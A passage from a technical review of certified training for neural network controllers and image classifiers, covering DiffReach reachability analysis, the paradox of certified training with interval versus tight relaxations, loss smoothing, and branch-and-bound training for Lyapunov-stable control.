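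*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) develops a related idea for walking, where the state should return to the same set after every cycle rather than settle at a point. The paper gives a condition for invariance that is differentiable in the system's parameters and uses it to design and certify a controller for a planar walking robot.

The largest system in Chaudhury and colleagues' tests is a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The controller sets the acceleration directly, so the model leaves out the tilting a real quadrotor needs to move sideways. Drag and coupling between the axes are the only nonlinear parts of the dynamics, and both are weak. At a speed of 1, drag changes the acceleration by only 0.01. Most of the relaxation error should therefore come from the network.

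The position starts anywhere in a cube 1 wide, and the goal is at (3, 3, 3). One obstacle is a sphere whose surface comes within 0.7 of the goal, so the boxes can't be very wide when they arrive. Here the loss has a term that grows once a box comes within a distance of 1 of an obstacle, so it penalises the box before they overlap, which the overlap term does not. After 3,000 rounds of training, all 20 boxes avoided both obstacles. The test included no concrete controller for comparison and no run without the volume term, so it shows that the method can handle six dimensions but not what abstract training contributed.

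### DiffReach and its shared linear form

Shen and Chou presented DiffReach, a differentiable analyser that runs on graphics processors, at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. It handles a quadrotor with 12 state variables, including the three orientation angles. Its main technical idea is to keep a linear link between the network and the dynamics.

DiffReach describes a set of states by a linear Taylor model,

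x = c + Az + r

Here c is the centre, each entry of z lies between −1 and 1, and r lies in an interval that covers whatever the linear part misses. CROWN produces a lower and an upper bound on the network's output, each linear in the input, and normally the two have different slopes. DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal, so the bounds differ only by a constant. The action then has the same form as the state, with the same z:

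u = d + Pz + s

where s lies in another interval. The dynamics can now combine x and u without forgetting that they depend on each other. In the one-dimensional example, x = 0.1z and u = −0.1kz, so x + u = 0.1(1 − k)z. The minus sign, which a plain interval for u would lose, survives.

Equal slopes make the relaxation somewhat looser. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3, the upper line has slope 0.75. The average gap between the upper and lower lines is 0.5 if the lower line has slope 1, and 0.75 if it also has slope 0.75. DiffReach uses equal slopes anyway, despite the looser bounds at each network evaluation, because they keep the dependence between state and action over the whole run.

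For continuous-time systems, DiffReach alternates between the controller and the differential equations, much as VEL does with Flow*. Unlike VEL's, its operations are all differentiable and fixed in size, so a graphics processor can analyse many sets at once. In a test on a discrete-time network model, DiffReach ran about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that analyses all the time steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly looser.

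Shen and Chou also ran the analyser on six quadrotors joined by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps, the certified sets averaged 1.37 times the size of densely sampled ones in the position dimensions, and the analysis took 0.2 seconds. This experiment tested only reachability analysis, and the training experiments used much smaller systems.

### Penalising width over a growing horizon

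Training adds a penalty on the reachable sets to an ordinary task loss:

task loss + λ · log(1 + V)

V is the sum of the box widths over all state variables and time steps in a run. Training averages the penalty over a batch of runs. For a controller, the task loss measures how far its actions and the resulting states differ from recorded runs of an existing controller.

A sum of widths is a better measure of a box's size than a product in high dimensions. If every width of a 12-dimensional box doubles, its volume grows 4,096-fold but the sum only doubles. A product can also be small when one side is long, if another is short enough, which can't happen with a sum. The logarithm limits the influence of very large sets, because the gradient with respect to any width is 1/(1 + V). Increasing one width by 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the penalty when V is 1, but only about 0.00001 when V is 1,000.

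Even so, Shen and Chou found that training could become unstable if it started with a long horizon and a large set of starting states. Error compounds with each step, and an untrained network hasn't yet learned to limit it. If the certified width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, after 20 steps it is over 3,300 times the original. A gradient from the end of such a run provides little information about how to correct the early steps.

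Shen and Chou's solution is a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder as training goes on. The horizon grows from one step to its full length while the radius of the starting set shrinks from a large value to the target value. The controller first learns to contain wide sets over short runs, then narrower sets over long runs. They don't report a run without the curriculum, so its contribution is unknown.

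Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) also use a curriculum over the horizon in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They start from a controller they have already trained by reinforcement learning and divide the starting set into a grid of cells. In phase k, they verify safety at step k and train further on the cells that fail, using the verifier's bounds together with the ordinary reward. They also store cells that came close to failing at earlier steps and keep training on them, because a controller that has just become safe at step 30 may no longer be safe at step 10.

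Long horizons also use a lot of memory because backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step it passes through. Wu and colleagues save memory by breaking the run into segments and backpropagating through only the last one. The box at the end of each segment becomes the starting set for the next, which discards some dependence between variables.

Their results include many controllers that do well in simulation but fail verification, which the earlier experiments lacked. They compared their method with five reinforcement learning methods that train on concrete states, and used 10 million samples to look for failures. The table gives the range over the five methods. The percentages in each row refer to the number of steps in the first column.

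| Task | Training | Safe in sampling | Verified safe | Steps verified for the whole starting set | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, 80 steps | Concrete | 99.9% | 88.5–99.8% | 7–8 | up to 383 |
| Lane following, 80 steps | Abstract | 100% | 100% | 80 | 214 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles, 50 steps | Concrete | 83.4–99.9% | 0–60.4% | 3–14 | up to 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles, 50 steps | Abstract | 100% | 100% | 50 | 401 |
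| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles, 50 steps | Concrete | 99.1–99.6% | 0–57.1% | 2–8 | up to 374 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles, 50 steps | Abstract | 100% | 100% | 50 | 364 |

With moving obstacles, all five concrete controllers were safe in more than 99% of the sampling test, but for four of them the verifier couldn't certify any of the starting set over 50 steps. Most of the gap between the sampled and certified results is probably verification error. The concrete controllers also had some real failures, and sampling found none after abstract training, so abstract training seems to have reduced both verification error and real failures.

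The abstract controllers earned slightly less reward than the concrete ones on the quadrotors and much less on lane following. In lane following, the best concrete controller was verified on 99.8% of the starting set and earned a reward of 383. The abstract controller was verified on the whole set and earned 214, 44% less. This is a clear case of conservatism if the extra caution was needed only for the proof, but the real failures among the concrete controllers may account for some of that caution.

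The comparison isn't matched for training effort, because the abstract method adds further training to a controller that has already learned the task. For the harder tasks, the method also divides the starting set among several controllers, using four for the quadrotor with fixed obstacles and two for the quadrotor with moving ones. The proofs apply to neural networks that approximate the dynamics, so they hold for the original equations only to the extent that the networks match them.

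### Regular against certified training

Shen and Chou call their form of abstract training "certified training." They compared it with regular training, which uses the task loss alone, on the quadrotor and on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The controllers had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Over 1,000 random starting sets, certified training produced much smaller certified sets and only slightly worse tracking or prediction. Its certified volumes were also much closer to the sampled lower bounds. They plot these results but don't give the numbers.

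Some of the remaining gap comes from sampling only 64 starting states per set. If the true states filled a 12-dimensional box evenly, the samples would span on average about 97% of the box's width in each dimension but only about 69% of its volume, so even a perfect verifier would appear to overestimate the volume by 45%. This affects regular and certified training alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

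Shen and Chou also apply the penalty to learned models of the dynamics. While a controller may shrink the reachable set by pulling the states together, a dynamics model may shrink it just by underestimating how far they spread. The prediction loss discourages this error, and comparison with samples from the true dynamics would reveal it if the certified volume were smaller than the sampled one. But the guarantee holds only for the learned model. Extending it to the real system would require a bound on the model's error, which Shen and Chou suggest adding to the reachable sets.

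Another experiment tested whether certified training improves actual behaviour, using a planner that repeatedly chooses actions by looking ahead with the learned model. Two versions used the same ordinary planning, one with regular models and the other with certified models. They performed about equally well with small disturbances or none, but with larger ones the version with regular models got much worse, especially on the quadrotor. Neither version used reachable sets while planning, so the certified models' advantage came from their training. A third version used certified models and also penalised unsafe or large reachable sets while planning. It had consistently higher success rates than the regular version under the larger disturbances.

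### Longer horizons

Shen and Chou then computed the quadrotor's reachable sets over horizons up to five times as long as the one in the comparison above. The table gives the median ratio of certified to sampled volume, excluding runs in which the certified volume became infinite.

| Horizon | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time dynamics model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
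| Continuous-time controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
| Continuous-time controller, starting set split in eight | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

Splitting helps most at the longest horizon, but at twice the base horizon the median ratio is higher with splitting than without it. The two rows cover different runs because the median excludes runs with infinite volume, and splitting cut the share of those runs from 42% to 24%. When splitting makes a difficult run's volume finite but still loose, that run enters the median and can raise it.

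The difference between 1.89 and 18.6 is also smaller than it looks. The discrete-time model has only three state variables, so a volume ratio of 1.89 means each width is about 24% too large. If the continuous-time volume covers all 12 state variables, a ratio of 18.6 means each width is about 28% too large. The infinite volumes are a more serious problem, because those runs can't be certified unless the user splits the starting set further or shortens the horizon. The table omits regular training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of certified training lasts beyond the training horizon.

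## Why a tighter abstraction can be harder to train against

Training against the tightest relaxation available can backfire, even when the goal is to reduce verification error, because a tight relaxation can produce a loss that is hard to minimize with gradient descent. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have compared many relaxations on the same tasks.

These classifiers have to label an image correctly even when its pixels change slightly. The abstract state is a box containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network correctly labels every image in the box. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly.

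### Training on plain intervals

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) is the crudest way to get such a proof. It passes an interval for each value through the network, stored as a centre and a half-width. If a neuron computes 2a − b, and a and b each lie within 0.1 of 0.5, the result has centre 0.5 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A ReLU is applied to each end of the interval separately. The last layer gives an interval for each label's score, and the training loss combines the lower bound for the right label with the upper bound for each wrong one.

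Training is unstable if it starts with the full box, so the usual schedule raises ε gradually from zero and shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. DiffReach's curriculum serves a similar purpose, although it shrinks its starting sets while lengthening the horizon.

IBP bounds are so loose that they certify very little about a network trained in the ordinary way. Yet for years, networks trained on these bounds often had higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter ones. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues investigated why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

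To measure *tightness*, they took one ordinary network, recorded the share of images that each relaxation could certify as ε grew, and computed the area under that curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The boxes were large, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for a fully connected network and the second is for a convolutional one.

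| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 / 86.8 | 40.4 / 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 / 83.7 | 39.6 / 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 70.5 / 75.4 | 41.1 / 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 / 69.8 | 35.0 / 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 / 70.2 | 30.2 / 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

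hBox, DeepZ and CROWN-IBP (R) are intermediate designs. hBox tracks linear relations exactly but uses an interval for any ReLU whose input range straddles zero. DeepZ encloses such a ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

IBP is the loosest of the five and gives the best result in five of the six comparisons. A few of the margins are fragile. The 74.0 for IBP was the best of ten random seeds, and their mean of 70.7 is level with CROWN-IBP (R). But on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the convolutional networks trained with CROWN and DeepZ are more than 16 points behind IBP, which is much too big a gap for the choice of seed to explain.

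These results must come from optimization rather than from what the relaxations can certify. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best possible hBox-trained network must be at least as good as the best possible IBP-trained one, but gradient descent doesn't reach it.

### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues point to two other properties of a relaxation. *Continuity* means the bounds never jump as the weights change. *Sensitivity* measures how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights.

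A network with one ReLU is enough to show a jump. Let

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

where x runs from −1 to 1 and w is the only trainable weight. CROWN needs a lower line for the ReLU, and it picks either the flat line at zero or the line with slope 1, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. For w at or below zero it picks the flat line, and the certified minimum of y is 1. As soon as w is above zero it picks the sloped line, and the certified minimum drops to w. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, and IBP gets it exactly right.

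Now suppose y must stay above 0.5. At w = 0.1, CROWN's certified violation is 0.4, all of it verification error. Gradient descent raises w towards 0.5, where the violation disappears, although lowering w by just 0.1 would also remove it. At w = −0.05, the violation and its gradient are both zero, but if another term in the loss moves w to 0.01, the violation jumps to 0.49.

hBox has a similar jump where a ReLU stops straddling zero. IBP and DeepZ have none, which Jovanović and colleagues prove for any ReLU network.

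Sensitivity is defined by shifting the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and writing the output bounds as functions of δ. For IBP and hBox, these functions are piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope of the upper line, h/(h − ℓ), is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights. The degree can grow with every layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the formula gives a worst-case degree of 2 · 3 · 64² = 24,576. Functions of high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

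Every relaxation in the table except IBP has at least one bad property. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are both. This fits the results, but with only five relaxations and three properties, it is not hard to find a fit.

A more controlled test used deliberately worsened versions of IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. The others widened it by an amount that never exceeded ω but jumped as the weights changed, which made them tighter than the first version but discontinuous. With ω = 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% on MNIST, a version with few jumps reached 81.8%, and one with a thousand times as many reached only 57.0%. The tighter bounds therefore helped when there were few jumps but not when there were many. With ω = 0.01, all versions reached 85% or 86%, so jumps mattered more when the bounds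 were already loose.

### Repairing one property at a time

Jovanović and colleagues modified existing relaxations to try to remove jumps and sensitivity, but most fixes made something else worse. Making CROWN always use the lower line with slope 1 removes the switch in the example above. But it creates a new jump where a ReLU becomes inactive, because the bound there changes from the sloped line to zero. Extending the sloped line to inactive ReLUs removes that jump too, but makes the relaxation far looser. Both versions trained worse networks than the original CROWN. Some other fixes helped, but none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

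The alternative is to leave the relaxation alone and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at θ by its average over random perturbations of the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Here ε perturbs the weights, not the image. Under mild conditions, the averaged loss provably has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere. In the one-ReLU example, the slope of the violation at w = 0.1 is −1, so descent increases w. With σ = 0.1, the slope of the averaged violation is about +0.37, because some perturbations move w across the jump to the side where the violation is lower. Descent now decreases w, to where the violation is zero.

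Balauca and colleagues estimate this gradient from paired perturbations of the weights, essentially as VEL does, so VEL was already smoothing its loss, intentionally or not. If σ is too small, the jumps remain, and if it is too large, smoothing also removes the useful minima.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network, checked by the same branch-and-bound verifier however it was trained. (Balauca and colleagues call their tight relaxation DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

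| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as we'd expect if a rough loss was the problem. But part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse. Its bounds didn't need smoothing, and the gradient estimate is noisy because 256 perturbed networks give only 128 directions in a space of more than 5,000 weights. Smoothed CROWN does better than IBP with an ordinary gradient on the small boxes and worse on the large ones. The smoothed runs also started from networks already trained on adversarial examples, unlike the others.

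A variant that needs less compute averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points, but it can miss jumps. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient is never positive on either side of the jump, so no average of such gradients can decrease w. The variant still worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a larger network reached 45.4% with IBP, 53.2% with unsmoothed CROWN and 54.9% with this variant, so most of the gain over IBP came from the tighter relaxation alone.

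Based on the time per epoch that Balauca and colleagues report, the last of these runs took about 350 GPU-hours. MTL-IBP, a leading interval-based method, took just over three GPU-hours and reached 53.8%.

### How far the paradox still holds

Box size already mattered in Jovanović and colleagues' experiments. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, DeepZ reached 92.5% on the fully connected network and IBP reached 89.5%. They note that the paradox rarely appears for boxes this small.

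Since then, most of the progress has come from mixing concrete and abstract training. MTL-IBP minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on an adversarial example)

The sampled loss is the loss on an adversarial example, which is the worst image that a search finds in the box. The mixed loss equals the sampled loss plus α times the gap between the certified and sampled losses. A small α therefore still penalises verification error, but less heavily than pure IBP does. The mixed loss isn't a sound bound, but it doesn't have to be, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

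*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a term that makes the network imitate a teacher trained only on adversarial examples. Its comparison of the two on CIFAR-10 is very close to the one we want for controllers. All figures are percentages, and certified accuracy is measured on the first 500 test images.

| ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
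|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher (concrete) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | Student (mixed) | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Teacher (concrete) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | Student (mixed) | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

For the smaller box, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy shrinks from 72 points to 6, while accuracy under attack falls by less than 3. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from the network being easier to verify. Standard accuracy falls by about 7 points for the smaller box and 23 for the larger, which makes training with the larger box very conservative.

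Intervals remain the usual choice for the abstract part of the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) says that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results. Balauca and colleagues' results for small boxes show that this claim is too strong.

Some of the apparent progress was also just better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same tuning budget and compared their whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. With ε = 8/255, IBP and a CROWN–IBP hybrid were still among the best when standard accuracy mattered more, and the newer mixed methods led when certified accuracy did, though the differences were modest. For smaller boxes, the mixed methods were clearly ahead. All four methods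 rely on intervals, so the comparison doesn't show how a fully tight relaxation would do with equally careful tuning.

The paradox still holds only in a fairly narrow case. Intervals are still hard to beat when the boxes are large and training uses ordinary gradients, but tight relaxations can do better on small boxes, especially with smoothing, if there is enough compute to use them.

### Functions that a relaxation cannot certify exactly

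Even a perfect optimiser would be limited by *expressiveness*, because there may be no network that both computes the right function and has tight bounds. Networks A and B in the previous section computed the same controller, but CROWN was exact only for B. For some functions, CROWN is not exact for any network that computes them.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for some data sets of three points on a line, interval arithmetic can't completely certify the classification by any ReLU network, whatever its size. This is compatible with an earlier theorem that networks certified by intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, because an approximation allows some error, while complete certification allows none.

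Tighter relaxations help up to a point. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that they allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable, and can allow it for exponentially more networks that encode the same function. That should give an optimiser more good solutions to find. But the paper also proves that even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can't be exact for convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several variables, a class that includes max(x₁, x₂).

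*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even convex relaxations that treat several neurons together remain incomplete, however much computation they use. They become complete if the verifier can also rewrite the network into an equivalent one or partition the input set.

A safe controller may still be certifiable, because a safety proof needs only enough margin to absorb the error. But a closed-loop verifier can have a much more basic limit. The crude verifier in the one-dimensional example adds the width of u to the width of x at every step, so it can't prove that any controller shrinks a set, regardless of the controller's architecture or training.

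### From one pass to a closed loop

A classifier processes its input box once, but a closed-loop run of 20 steps resembles a network 20 times as deep with the same weights in every block. Balauca and colleagues expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where errors can grow exponentially, and the same reasoning applies to long horizons. This is a good reason not to choose intervals for training controllers just because they are preferred for training classifiers.

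Interval bounds also become much less smooth when the network runs in a loop. For the classifier, the bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights, but a controller uses that layer again at every step. In the one-dimensional example, the certified half-width after three steps was 0.1(1 + k)³, which is cubic in the controller's only weight, k. At k = 0.5, the slope of the half-width with respect to k is about 0.7 after three steps and about 4,400 after 20.

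Tight relaxations also have this problem, in addition to problems of their own. For a ReLU, DiffReach's equal-slope rule gives the same parallel lines as DeepZ, so this part of its analysis has no jumps but can be highly sensitive. This sensitivity may be one reason Shen and Chou found training unstable at long horizons, but errors that compound with each step would also explain it.

Training with tight relaxations works well when the input boxes are small, which gives controllers an advantage over classifiers. A controller that pulls states together makes its later boxes smaller, whereas a classifier can't change the size of its input box. Splitting the starting set during training also makes the boxes smaller.

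Controllers are also small enough to make smoothing by random perturbation practical. Balauca and colleagues' smallest network has about 1,100 weights, close to the 1,170 parameters of the unicycle controller trained through CROWN. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, their network reached 82.5% with IBP, 68.5% with CROWN and an ordinary gradient, and 85.0% with CROWN and paired perturbations. But on the unicycle, estimated gradients worked poorly, while the ordinary gradient through CROWN succeeded. Smoothing is worth trying when training against a tight verifier stalls, but it isn't obviously the right default for a controller.

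The final check should include the relaxation used in training. Jovanović and colleagues' fully connected IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 74.0% under IBP but 3.7% under CROWN, which is tighter by their measure. IBP certified nothing for the CROWN-trained network. Training had made each network easy to certify with one particular verifier, so a controller that fails under a different verifier, even a nominally tighter one, may still be provably safe under the one used in training.

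## Certified bounds against counterexamples in training for stability

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CT-BaB, which splits boxes throughout training so that tight relaxations work well. The baseline, an earlier system from an overlapping group of researchers, uses *counterexample-guided training*, which repeatedly searches for individual states where the property fails and trains on them. Both systems use the same network architectures and the same final verifier, α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in that year's competition.

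### Proving stability one step at a time

A stable system returns to a chosen resting state, called the *equilibrium*. For a quadrotor, this could be hovering in place. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. A reachable set over a fixed number of steps can't directly prove that the system will return, because it may take any number of steps to settle.

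A *Lyapunov function* V avoids the problem. It gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V by at least a fixed fraction κ, the system must converge:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

Here x′ is the state after x. The condition has to hold only in the region where the proof claims convergence. For CT-BaB, this is the set of states with V(x) < ρ inside a large box B, with ρ fixed at 1 during training. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) calls such a set a certified inner approximation of the region of attraction. Verification error makes certified violations too large and certified regions too small.

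The violation at a state x is

g(x) = min( ρ − V(x), rise(x) + exit(x) )

where rise(x) is max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0), and exit(x) is how far x′ lies outside B, added up over the state variables. So g(x) is zero or less if x lies outside the claimed region, or if V falls by enough and the next state stays in B. Training has to achieve this for every x in B.

The smaller test systems use κ = 0.001, but the quadrotor with full state information uses κ = 0, so the inequality only stops V from rising. That keeps the quadrotor in the claimed region, but convergence needs a strict decrease.

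### The two objectives

Counterexample-guided training searches for states x̂ⱼ where g is positive and minimises the sum of their violations:

Σⱼ max(g(x̂ⱼ), 0)

CT-BaB divides B into n boxes, computes an upper bound ḡ on the violation anywhere in each box, and minimises the average:

(1/n) Σᵢ max(ḡ(Bᵢ) + ε, 0)

The small margin ε is 0.01. The first objective uses sampled violations and the second uses certified ones.

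CT-BaB computes its bounds with CROWN but uses plain intervals for the hidden layers. This saves time and, given the paradox of certified training, may also make the loss easier to minimise.

The one-dimensional example from the first section, with x′ = x + u and u = −kx, shows how much splitting can help even the crude verifier. Let V(x) = |x| and κ = 0. With k = 0.5, V halves at every step. But for the box from 0.1 to 0.2, the verifier finds only that V(x) is at least 0.1 and V(x′) is at most 0.15, so it reports a possible rise of 0.05. If we split the box at 0.15, it can prove that V doesn't rise in either half.

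For k between 0 and 1, this verifier can prove the condition on a box from a to b whenever b ≤ (1 + k)a. Covering the states from 0.001 to 0.2 takes 56 boxes with k = 0.1, 14 with k = 0.5 and 8 with k = 1. The best controller, k = 1, is also the easiest to verify, because a strong pull towards the equilibrium leaves more room for verification error. In contrast, minimising the certified width led to the useless k = 0.

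The boxes also have to get smaller near the equilibrium. With k = 0.5, an evenly spaced grid would need 398 boxes instead of 14. No box that contains zero can pass, however small. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the baseline's proof leaves out a small rectangle around the equilibrium.

### The training loop

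CT-BaB starts with a uniform grid of about 40,000 to 58,000 boxes. After 100 training steps, it begins to split any box in the current batch that CROWN can't verify. It tries halving the box along each dimension and keeps the split whose two halves have the lowest total loss. These halves replace the original box in the training set.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), the first version of the work, shows that most of these splits occur where at least one state variable is close to its equilibrium value, much as in the one-dimensional example. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 34 million. Splitting all the boxes evenly to reach that number would only shorten each side to about a third of its length, so the choice of which boxes to split, and in which direction, matters a great deal.

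One of the two remaining terms in the loss comes from a ten-step gradient search for the worst state in each box. It penalises the largest violation found, so that training can remove real counterexamples before the bounds become tight. Its weight is 0.0001, but the certified term averages over a batch of 30,000 boxes. If the search term takes the maximum over the same batch, the worst counterexample gets about three times the weight of any single box in the certified term.

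The other term keeps the claimed region from nearly vanishing. Since g is zero or less wherever V(x) ≥ ρ, the optimiser could otherwise satisfy the condition almost everywhere by raising V. CT-BaB therefore samples random states in B. If the share with V(x) < ρ is below a target, it penalises the sampled states with larger values of V. The target was 10% for the quadrotor, but the region finally certified fills only about 2% of B. The final check used ρ = 0.9 instead of 1, which explains only a small part of the shortfall, so this term was probably still pushing the region outwards when training ended.

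Shi and colleagues tested the splitting rule by replacing it with two simpler alternatives on the quadrotor. One used a finer grid from the start and never split it. The other split each unverified box along its longest side.

| Splitting rule | Boxes at the end | Proved by CROWN, all boxes | Proved by CROWN, boxes not shown to be outside the claimed region | Full proof | Volume of claimed region |
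|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 34.1 million | 88.2% | 87.0% | yes | 54.39 |
| Fixed fine grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.3% | no | 0.08 |
| Longest side | 20.5 million | 90.1% | 55.6% | no | 0.0095 |

The fixed grid has nearly twice as many boxes as the default and the highest share proved, but most of those proofs are vacuous because they concern states outside a tiny region. With more weight on the region term, training failed to converge for either variant and left many real counterexamples. The longest side may be a poor choice to split because the sides have different units, such as metres and radians per second, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which split would tighten the bounds most.

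### Results against the baseline

The table gives the 2024 results for the smaller systems and the 2026 results for the quadrotors. Path tracking means steering a planar vehicle along a path. A lower torque limit makes a task harder.

| System | Verification time, baseline | Verification time, CT-BaB | Certified region, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 32 s | 2.1× |
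| Pendulum, small torque | 25 s | 26 s | 1.5× |
| Path tracking, large torque | 39 s | 31 s | 1.2× |
| Path tracking, small torque | 34 s | 27 s | 1.1× |
| Planar quadrotor, state feedback | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16× |
| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164× |

With *state feedback*, the controller receives the full state, while with *output feedback* it receives only sensor readings, here from a lidar with four beams. A second network estimates the state from these readings, so the proof must also cover the estimation errors. This quadrotor model has four state variables and four errors, so the boxes have eight dimensions.

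The volume ratios overstate how much wider the certified regions are. If the regions have similar shapes, a 16-fold volume in six dimensions makes each width about 60% larger, and a 164-fold volume in eight dimensions makes each about 90% larger. Verification can't get much faster on the smaller systems, because much of the time is spent starting the verifier. On the pendulum with large torque, the certified region already fills 86% of B, so the box itself may be limiting the region's size.

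In the 2024 version, training on a single graphics card took 6 to 32 minutes for the four smaller cases and 107 minutes for the state-feedback quadrotor. Training started from random weights, whereas the baseline has to start from a *linear quadratic regulator*, a classical linear controller that works well near the equilibrium.

Li and colleagues reran the baseline and the 2024 version of CT-BaB with five random seeds each, and their results are less one-sided. The region sizes below are averages, and the percentages are the share of runs that succeeded.

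| System | Baseline region | Baseline success | CT-BaB region | CT-BaB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.4 | 80% | 20.2 | 80% |
| Double integrator | 18.2 | 60% | 130.3 | 60% |
| Pendulum, large torque | 70.6 | 100% | 487.5 | 80% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 217.3 | 60% | 306.3 | 40% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 24.1 | 100% | 15.3 | 60% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 14.9 | 100% | 12.5 | 100% |
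| Planar quadrotor, state feedback | 2.3 | 100% | 44.5 | 80% |

CT-BaB's large gain on the quadrotor holds up, but the baseline has the larger region on path tracking. CT-BaB succeeds less often than the baseline on four of the seven systems and more often on none. On a cart-pole, which isn't in the table, only one of CT-BaB's five runs succeeded. The baseline's pendulum results look odd, since its region is smaller with more torque. In the original comparison, its region with more torque was 239, so the rerun may have been poorly tuned.

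### What the comparison isolates

The shared architectures and verifier rule out two common confounders, but several other things changed along with the objective. CT-BaB splits its training set, uses a different term to enlarge the region, and starts from random weights. In the 2026 version, it also passes the final verifier the boxes from training, so verification can start from a partition that already suits the controller.

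Reusing the boxes accounts for much of the reduction in verification time. For the state-feedback quadrotor, the 2024 version didn't reuse them and took 11.5 minutes, about six times faster than the baseline, for a region 16 times as large. The further 14-fold drop to 49 seconds probably comes mostly from reuse, though other changes between the versions may have contributed.

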